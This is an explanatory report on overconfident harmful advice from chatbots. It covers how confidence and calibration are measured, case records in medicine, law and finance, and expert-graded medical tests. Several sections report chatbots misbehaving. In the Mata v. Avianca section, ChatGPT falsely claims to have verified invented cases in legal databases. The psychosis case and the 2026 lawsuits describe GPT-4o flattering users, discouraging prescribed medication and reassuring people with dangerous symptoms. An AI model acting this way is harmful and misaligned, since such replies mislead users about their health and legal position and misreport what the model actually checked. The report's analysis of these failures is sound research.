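# Overconfident harmful advice from language models, and whether knowing their own limits would prevent it

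## What overconfident advice is and how confidence is measured

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers train them on very large bodies of writing, then adjust them to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, respond to almost any question, including ones people would otherwise take to a doctor, solicitor or financial adviser. Many of their answers are right, but wrong answers can be just as fluent and specific, which makes it hard for readers to tell the difference.

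Overconfident harmful advice is wrong advice that would cause harm if followed and that comes without an appropriate signal of doubt. A wrong release date for a film does not qualify, because it harms nobody. A wrong drug dose does not qualify either if the answer makes clear that the figure is uncertain and that a pharmacist should check it, because the reader has been warned. A recommendation to consult a professional is not an appropriate signal if it is added to every reply, because it gives the reader no reason to trust one reply less than another.

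Overconfident harmful advice overlaps with what researchers call hallucination, a plausible false statement produced by a model, but each can occur without the other. A model may invent a court case for a short story, where nobody relies on it. Advice can also cause harm when every sentence in it is true of some people but not of the person asking.

Many people now ask AI tools for help with health, legal and money questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools at least monthly for health information or advice, up from 17% in June 2024. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a British survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 1,428 people reported a legal dispute in the previous two years; 233 of them, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it. *AI Consumer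 Research*, a survey of 5,026 people that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned in April 2026, found that 16% used AI for some personal finance task. Only 20% of respondents to the FCA survey trusted AI tools to admit when they do not know something.

### From wrong answer to harm

Whether a model's wrong answer harms someone depends on whether the model registers doubt, whether its text expresses that doubt, and whether the person then acts differently. A model registers doubt if something measurable inside it, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, differs between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are likely to be wrong. The text can express doubt through hedged wording, a percentage, or abstention, which means declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known. Such harm has been documented in medicine, law and finance,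 but case records show only the answer and what followed, not the model's internal state.

Self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, comes early in this chain and can prevent harm only if the later parts also work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it is not. At the end of the chain, people do not automatically follow the advice they get. Among the FCA respondents who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion, depending on the product, and most said they compared it with other sources. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they checked.

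Most studies test one link in the chain at a time, using different models and different people, so any claim about the whole chain has to combine results from separate studies.

### Why the answer is wrong

The right behaviour depends on where the error comes from. Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge because its training data omits, for example, the dosing of a rarely used drug or last month's change to a tax rule. It should then look the matter up or say that it cannot answer. Sometimes the question lacks information. The answer to "How long do I have to sue my landlord?" depends on the jurisdiction and the kind of claim, so even a model that could state every limitation period correctly should ask for these details before answering. Sometimes the question contains a false assumption. Someone who asks which antibiotic works best against flu should be told that antibiotics do not act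 on viruses, because naming any antibiotic would be wrong, even with caveats.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets that cover all of these, along with questions that depend on subjective interpretation or outdated information. The distinctions matter because a single confidence figure doesn't show which case applies. A reading of 50% might mean that the model doesn't know the rule well, or that the rule depends on a fact the user left out, and asking the user can resolve only the second problem. Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner, complained about AI in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) that "it's not asking you all the questions."

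Experiments do not always separate the sources of error either. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The paper treats this as a test of missing clinical information, but the clinical details are unchanged and only the right answer is missing from the list. That is closer to a false premise, and a model that could work out the true diagnosis might reasonably decline to call the information insufficient.

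With that reservation, the experiment shows that abstaining and expressing doubt are separate behaviours. GPT-4o chose the "insufficient information" option on 38.2% of the questions and the newer GPT-5 on 19.2%, so GPT-5 did worse on abstention. But GPT-5 gave lower confidence scores for its answers, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence (a threshold of 0.8) on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Which model would have been the safer adviser depends on whether a person heeds a low confidence score.

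Advice can cause harm through errors of commission or errors of omission. Errors of commission are wrong statements, such as a wrong dose or deadline. Errors of omission are harmful failures to give advice that the model should have given. Suppose a man describes crushing chest pain and asks what helps with heartburn. A reply listing antacids might be accurate line by line and still be dangerous, because it never tells him to call an ambulance. Clinicians call this under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. The discussion of confidence that follows is hard to apply to omissions, because a probability of being right applies to a statement, and an omission has no statement to assess. Abstention can also be an omission if the person needed urgent direction.

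### Measuring confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. One is stated confidence, the certainty a model expresses in words or as a number when asked. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) had each model answer a medical question, then sent the question and answer back and asked it to rate the answer from 0 to 100. Ordinary users never see such a number and have only the tone of the reply to go on. Boie and colleagues also caution that models may use the scale differently, so a gap between two models' ratings can reflect how they express confidence as much as how well they know their own limits.

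Internal confidence is a probability of being right that researchers read from a model's output probabilities or its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a raw score to each of A, B, C and D when it produces its answer letter. Researchers convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one and take the probability of the chosen letter. Confidence in free-form advice is harder to measure because thousands of wordings can have the same meaning. Internal and stated confidence can differ. In the experiment with the deleted options, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Mistral-7B, a small model with publicly available weights, averaged 0.998, while the probability of its chosen letter averaged 0.657.

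Whichever kind of confidence researchers use, the basic standard is calibration, which means that confidence agrees with accuracy. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80%, 80% are right. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the correct one and $c$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

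Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day. If each person asked one question and a perfectly calibrated model answered them all at 99% confidence, it would still give more than 400,000 wrong answers a day. So a single confident error cannot show that a model is miscalibrated, and testing calibration requires many answers.

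The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence (often ten bands of equal width), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, too little confidence raises ECE just as too much does.

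Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting ties as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

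The third measure is the rate of confident errors, the share of all answers that are wrong and also carry confidence at or above some threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{confident-error rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } \hat{y} \neq y \text{ and } c \geq \tau}{n}$$

It comes closest to the failure that matters in advice, though it depends on the threshold, and researchers choose different ones.

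Take a model that answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers at 95% confidence, of which 64 are right, and 20 answers at 55%, of which 11 are right. Overall accuracy is 75%. In the high-confidence group accuracy is 64/80, or 80%, so the gap is 0.15; in the low-confidence group accuracy is 55% and the gap is zero. That gives

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.12.$$

AUROC compares each of the 75 right answers with each of the 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 576 pairs (64 × 9) and the lower in 176 (11 × 16), and the other 1,123 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,137.5 out of 1,875, or about 0.61. With the threshold at 90%, the 16 wrong answers in the high-confidence group are confident errors, which is 16% of all answers. One in five of the answers given at 95% confidence is wrong, although that figure implies one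 in twenty.

A model that attaches 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence, so that confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of example to explain why calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A stock disclaimer on every reply has the same limitation, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike.

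Relabeling every 95% as 80% and leaving the 100 answers unchanged would also repair the original model's calibration without improving its discrimination.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Confident errors (90% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 95% and 55% | 75% | 0.12 | 0.61 | 16% |
| Same answers, with 95% relabelled as 80% | 75% | 0 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Always uses 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

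Each of the three models gives 25 wrong answers. Relabelling reduces the number counted as confident errors to zero, and it may help if people treat an 80% answer more warily than a 95% one. But users still receive the 16 wrong answers, mixed in with 64 right ones that have the same confidence label.

A good AUROC also needs careful interpretation. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 answers and included a predictor that set its confidence by the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer. It achieved a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a predictor could help an adviser recognise hard questions and refer them elsewhere, but it would not catch a mistake on an easy question.

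Discrimination limits what abstention can achieve. If the model in the worked example declined its 20 low-confidence questions, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, would fall to 80%, and its accuracy on the rest would rise from 75% to 80%. It would withhold 9 wrong answers and 11 right ones, and would still give 16 wrong answers. The model whose confidence is always 75% cannot improve its accuracy this way, because any cut-off keeps all of its answers or none. The best cut-off depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with withholding a right one, and Boie and colleagues conclude that no single cut-off suits every use.

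## Recorded cases in medicine, law and finance

Calibration and discrimination describe how a model performs over many answers. A case record covers a single conversation or court filing, but it shows how a person acted on the answer and what happened next, which most tests leave out. These records include doctors' reports on unusual patients and judges' explanations of why they fined a lawyer. More recently, plaintiffs have quoted long chat logs in complaints against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, though a complaint gives only one side's allegations.

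### Medicine

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood chloride appeared far too high. After considering a broad range of causes and consulting a poison control service, his doctors diagnosed bromism (bromide poisoning), which can produce a falsely high chloride reading because bromide registers as chloride on the usual laboratory test. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). During his first day in hospital he became more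 paranoid, heard voices and tried to escape, and the staff placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He stayed for three weeks and recovered.

As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice concerned the sodium. He decided to remove the chloride instead. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

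The patient's doctors never had his conversation log, so nobody knows exactly what he asked. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Such an answer was therefore easy to get, though the patient may have seen a different one.

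Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and Eichenberger and colleagues suggest that the passage the man read probably concerned uses such as cleaning. If the model gave him an answer like the one they received, it could have been right to be highly confident that bromide can replace chloride. But it lacked the information to answer safely. It needed to recognise that a safe answer depended on whether he meant to eat the bromide, and it could have asked him. It is unclear whether a hedge would have changed his mind, since he had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as a personal experiment.

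Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Those terms cover every reply equally, so they gave the man no reason to distrust this particular reply.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case from Switzerland and includes the patient's question and part of the answer. A 63-year-old man had episodes of double vision after catheter ablation, a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had treated him called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they returned. They did return. He already suspected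 a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation.

ChatGPT answered yes. It listed medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes, and advised him to tell his doctor about any visual disturbance, but added that most such disturbances are temporary and improve on their own. The published excerpt does not mention stroke. He stayed at home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later, after a third episode. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain that can be a warning of a stroke. Scans showed no sign of a stroke, and he went home after two days with no remaining symptoms. ChatGPT's answer had contributed to a day's delay in seeking care for a condition in which delay is dangerous.

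In the log, the man asked whether something was possible and received a correct yes, along with a reassuring generalisation. The harm came from the failure to tell a recent heart patient with double vision that he might be having a stroke. Based on the log, this was under-triage, a narrower description than the erroneous diagnosis reported by Saenger and colleagues. A confidence score for the statement "yes, it is possible" would rightly have been high.

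Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the omission well either, since ChatGPT could evidently link the symptom to a stroke. When the doctors reworded the question to ask directly whether the disturbance could be a stroke, its reply included that possibility and urged prompt care. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, advised seeing a doctor right away even when given the patient's original wording.

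Advice to seek care also failed to protect the man. His specialist had told him to do so if the symptoms returned, and ChatGPT's answer also directed him to a doctor. He later described the doctors' explanation as partly incomprehensible and the chatbot's as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". He wanted reassurance, and the fluent answer made it easy to find. A human specialist had also reassured him before he consulted ChatGPT.

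### When a patient asks whether the advice is correct

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript provided by the patient, so it had much more of the model's wording to work from. The patient, a man in his 30s, came to a British emergency department about a week after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours over six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. Throughout that week he had long conversations with GPT-4o, then a model available in ChatGPT. Doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features and prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He refused it and said the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision.

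The transcript supports his account. ChatGPT's replies discouraged him from taking olanzapine and described his state as an awakening that doctors might misread. When he asked whether its answers were correct, ChatGPT replied that they were "correct for your situation" and appealed to modern neuroscience for support. He had checked how far to trust the advice, as a cautious person might, but the confidence ChatGPT expressed was no guide to whether the advice was sound.

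ChatGPT also advised the patient to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and that it is impossible to determine how much the conversations contributed. The patient later stopped olanzapine against medical advice and continued to recover, which makes it even harder to tell how much his first refusal harmed him. The firmest finding is that he refused a prescribed treatment while very ill, partly because of what ChatGPT had told him.

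Shah and Morrin connect the replies with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree too much with users or flatter them. A sycophantic reply follows what the user seems to want to hear, and may do so even when the model's internal confidence is low, so knowing its limits may not prevent such a reply.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Three American lawsuits from 2026 make similar allegations about GPT-4o. Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* describes the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. She feared that lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, was slowing her speech and thinking while she looked for a new job. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to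 reduce epilepsy medication*, which draws on a New York Times review of her chat logs, reports that ChatGPT called the plan reasonable and achievable. Her parents allege that ChatGPT then produced a schedule that cut her dose to zero in about 25 days.

The New York Times counted at least 158 times that Wan raised worries about reducing the drug. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but in many conversations, including some about worrying symptoms, it did not. When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it answered, "You have absolutely no need to worry." Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered reducing the drug for a patient like her.

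She died in February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports their claim that her blood level of lamotrigine had fallen to about a fifth of the usual therapeutic minimum. No court had ruled on the allegations when that report was published. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was no longer available and that newer models are better at recognising situations that may need urgent attention.

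*ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (Reuters, 2026) summarises a complaint by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida. He alleges that GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home when he had recurrent dizzy spells, and that it described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries), which he survived. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. An OpenAI spokesman replied that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that blaming chatbots for all of a person's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

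Winters alleges that early replies told him to consult a professional and that later ones stopped doing so. In Wan's complaint, by the newspaper's account, advice to see a doctor gave way within hours to praise for not relying on a prescription. A referral to a doctor can signal doubt if it appears more often when the danger is greater. On these accounts, the referrals became rarer as the danger grew, so a user who watched for them would have wrongly concluded that the danger was falling.

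The third suit concerns abstention. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose, and his parents allege that he was following advice that GPT-4o had given and approved. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, the family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drug use. The family claims that it later gave him personal recommendations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes at some length. If that is accurate, the model could decline such questions but stopped doing so. Testing each question once, in a new conversation, would have recorded the refusal but missed the later recommendations.

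All three complaints concern a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. Reuters also reports that in April 2025 the company released and then reversed an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. The suits therefore provide little evidence of how a current model would respond.

### Law

Invented legal citations come to light far more reliably than medical errors, because lawyers and judges can check a citation in minutes. The case that made them famous is Mata v. Avianca, decided by a federal court in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers responded with a brief that cited several decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had found them through ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking them.

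The court record shows that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for any confusion and claimed that it had double-checked and that the case did exist and appeared in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it answered that they were real too and could be found in the same databases. Varghese was fictitious, and the version of ChatGPT he used could not search either database, so it could not have made the check it claimed.

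This is a recorded failure of self-report, like the exchange in Shah and Morrin's transcript. Asking the same model a second question produced another fluent answer, this time about the first one, but no new evidence. If the model's internal state reflected any doubt, a direct question did not reveal it.

Judge P. Kevin Castel held the two lawyers and their firm responsible and fined them $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented decisions after both Avianca and the court questioned whether the decisions existed. Castel also agreed with Avianca that the claim was filed too late, so Mata would have lost his case even without the invented decisions.

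Willison (2025), a software developer who had written about the case at the time, recalled hoping that the story would spread widely enough to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake. Later cases have disappointed him. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at the business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of legal decisions from around the world. It tracks decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually false citations but sometimes other kinds of argument. Charlotin also includes some decisions where one side alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it, which he describes as his own judgment call.

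The database has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court* reported 129 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, and Charlotin's page listed 1,455 a year later. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), from the technology blog tinyapps, recorded 1,545 in early June. On 12 October 2026 the page listed 2,184, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill, and 1,492 of those (68%) came from the United States.

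| Date | Cases listed | Who recorded the count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| Mid-May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 12 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Charlotin added just over 30 cases to his list in May 2025, or about one a day. Between late April and mid-October 2026 he added 832, or about five a day. Some additions may be older decisions that he found late, so these figures are only a rough measure of how fast the problem is growing.

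The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. Lawyers have a professional duty to check citations and usually have access to the legal databases needed to do it. Felicity Harber, who appealed against a British tax penalty in 2023 without a lawyer, gave the tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false or how to check them. For someone in her position, the tone of a model's answer may be the only guide to its reliability.

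Two American appeals courts addressed the problem in 2026. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief in which it found 21 fabricated quotations or serious misrepresentations. The judges indicated that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid when they asked her about it. As in Mata, the penalty reflected both the error and the lawyer's conduct afterward.

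The other ruling is United States v. Farris, from the Sixth Circuit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites it to support its point that specialised legal research systems also hallucinate, even though they retrieve documents from a legal database before answering. The model may retrieve a real decision but misdescribe what the judges decided. This error is harder to catch than an invented case name, because a reader who looks up the citation will find a real case. UNC Law Library also mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities they identify exist and are accurately cited.

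In every confirmed case in Charlotin's database, someone filed a model's text without checking it adequately. The inclusion rule guarantees this, because a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for precedents, looks them up and discards the false ones never appears in a judgment. The database is strong evidence that people rely on invented citations, including people whose profession obliges them to check. It cannot show how often the models hedged, or how often a hedge stopped someone from relying on a false citation.

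Bad legal strategy is harder to detect than a false citation. It is the subject of a suit that Nippon Life Insurance Company filed against OpenAI in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 "with prejudice", meaning that she could not bring the claim again (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). She later wanted to reopen it. By Nippon's account, which Bloomberg Government summarises in *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final. She then turned to ChatGPT.

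Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to challenge the settlement and helped her draft a motion against it. It claims that she then filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, and brought a new lawsuit when the court turned her down. In the complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon describes the resulting arguments as "legally questionable" and claims that ChatGPT had access to the settlement agreement, which would mean that the failure did not come from a missing fact.

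OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool that relies on statistics" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that American federal judges are seeing more self-represented litigants who draft their papers with AI. The allegations are still only the claims of Nippon, which has an interest in blaming the software for its legal costs.

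The case suggests that warnings alone may not be enough. Dela Torre's lawyer, who knew her case, had already warned her, and according to Nippon she went looking for another opinion. A hedged answer from ChatGPT would have had to persuade her when her lawyer's warning had not. Refusing to draft the motions might have been more effective, because it would have made 21 of them much harder to produce.

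### Finance

None of the cases above involved an investment or a pension, and such losses would probably seldom reach a public record. A blood test can confirm a poisoning, and a database search can show that a judgment was invented, but a poor investment may look like bad luck. Market movements can also make bad advice profitable or good advice unprofitable, so the result alone doesn't show how good the advice was.

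Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to put £20,000, invests it all in the single fund it suggests, and loses £3,000 when the fund falls by 15%. If they would otherwise have bought a broad index fund that fell by 12%, they would have lost £2,400 anyway, so the advice cost them £600. To claim even that £600, they would have to show what they would have bought instead. Losses from pension advice can take years or decades to appear, and by then the conversation may be gone.

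People in the FCA's survey said they also check AI's suggestions against other sources, which makes it difficult to attribute a later loss to any one source. The usual complaint routes are also poorly suited to these losses. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, deals with complaints about financial businesses, and a general-purpose chatbot is not a regulated adviser with a file on the customer. Someone who loses money this way may have nobody to complain to, in which case no official records the loss.

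In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a relative's funeral, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline later refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's answer contained a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal did not think he should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. The loss could be traced to the chatbot because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the loss was the difference between two fares, and the chatbot belonged to the company that owed the money.

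Moffatt's case was a consumer law case, and the decision doesn't establish that the chatbot ran on a large language model. Unlike Moffatt, someone who acts on a general chatbot's view of a mortgage or a share will usually have no agreed measure of the loss and no clear party to claim against.

### What the cases leave out

Case records don't include the total number of answers the models gave, so they can't establish how often the advice is harmful. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask healthcare questions, but nobody knows how many of them receive dangerous advice or act on it. A handful of published cases is consistent with a very low rate of harm or a fairly high one that doctors rarely detect.

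The same gap makes the growth of Charlotin's database hard to interpret. If the number of court filings written with AI rose fivefold while the share containing an invented case fell by half, the count would still grow to two and a half times its size, even though the tools and their users had become more reliable. The count would also rise if judges became more suspicious, even if the filings themselves did not change.

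Some cases are also more likely to be detected than others. The bromide poisoning came to light because a laboratory result looked strange, a poison control service recognised the pattern, and the patient recovered well enough to mention ChatGPT. If he had not mentioned it, his case would have been published as ordinary bromism, if at all. Errors of omission, such as failing to tell someone to seek care, are especially likely to go unnoticed. A person who stays at home with a dangerous symptom and gets better has no reason to report the advice, and if the person dies, there may be nobody else who knows about the conversation.

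The case records often omit some or all of the model's wording. Eichenberger and colleagues had none of it, and Saenger and colleagues printed only part. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that their patient may have set the tone in another chat that they never saw. In the lawsuits, lawyers or journalists selected the published excerpts, and they naturally choose the most striking lines. An answer that looks overconfident in a quotation may have had a caveat in the next sentence.

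The most serious gap in the case files is that they cannot show how much hedging helps, because no case arises when a model hedges and the person checks and avoids the mistake. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. If it hedges 500 of them, and people act on 10% of the unhedged answers and 1% of the hedged ones, 50 people are harmed after unhedged answers and 5 after hedged ones. If it hedges only 91, and people ignore the hedges and act on 5.5% of all the answers, the numbers harmed are again about 50 and 5.

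A researcher with only the 55 case files could not tell these two situations apart. A model that recognised and voiced its doubts more often would protect people in the first situation, where hedging prevents nine out of ten of the harms an answer would otherwise have caused, but not in the second.

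## Expert-graded tests of medical advice

In a graded test, researchers choose a set of questions, keep every answer and have doctors or other specialists mark each one. They can then calculate what share of the answers were dangerous, which isn't possible with case records because the total number of answers is missing. That share applies only to the chosen questions, and none of the tests described here drew its questions at random from what people ask chatbots. Much of the debate about these tests is over how much the results depend on the choice of questions or the form in which the model had to answer.

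### Questions that invite misinformation

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published an audit of five free chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), and two experts rated the 250 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

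The team tested the chatbots in February 2025, when some were already old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (the model behind Meta AI), Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

The questions were also deliberately hard. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the team picked fields already prone to misinformation. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the questions resembled common health queries and online claims, and the team designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards. If one health question in ten were of this kind,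 and chatbots gave problematic answers to half of those and 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be 9.5%. The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can convert the audit's figure into a rate for everyday use. The title of the news account *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* also overstates the finding because the experts rated the answers "problematic" rather than wrong, and most of those were only somewhat problematic.

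Loaded questions still deserve testing, because people do ask them. The man who poisoned himself with bromide looked for a substitute for chloride because he had already decided that chloride was the problem. Other researchers have planted false claims in medical notes to see whether models repeat them. Tiller and colleagues got worse results from open-ended questions than from closed ones. That is plausible, since a model can repeat the settled answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" but has to choose what to include and what to warn about when asked "Which supplements should I take during chemotherapy?" Requests for advice are usually open-ended, like the second question.

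The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, but more hedging would not necessarily have improved their scores. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* notes that the faults included hedging that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. For example, someone who asks whether a clinic's stem cell injections cure arthritis might read that some experts are sceptical while others report success. Counting hedges would make this answer look cautious, but its doubt is misplaced, and a reader might book the injections.

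The differences between the chatbots were small. Grok's answers were problematic 58% of the time, ChatGPT's 52% and Meta AI's 50%. Each chatbot gave 50 answers, so Grok gave only four more problematic answers than Meta AI. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. None of them reliably produced a fully accurate list of references, a problem also seen in the court filings.

### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

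OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Three physicians used published guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes a level of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. The team then ran every vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether family or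 friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as lack of transport.

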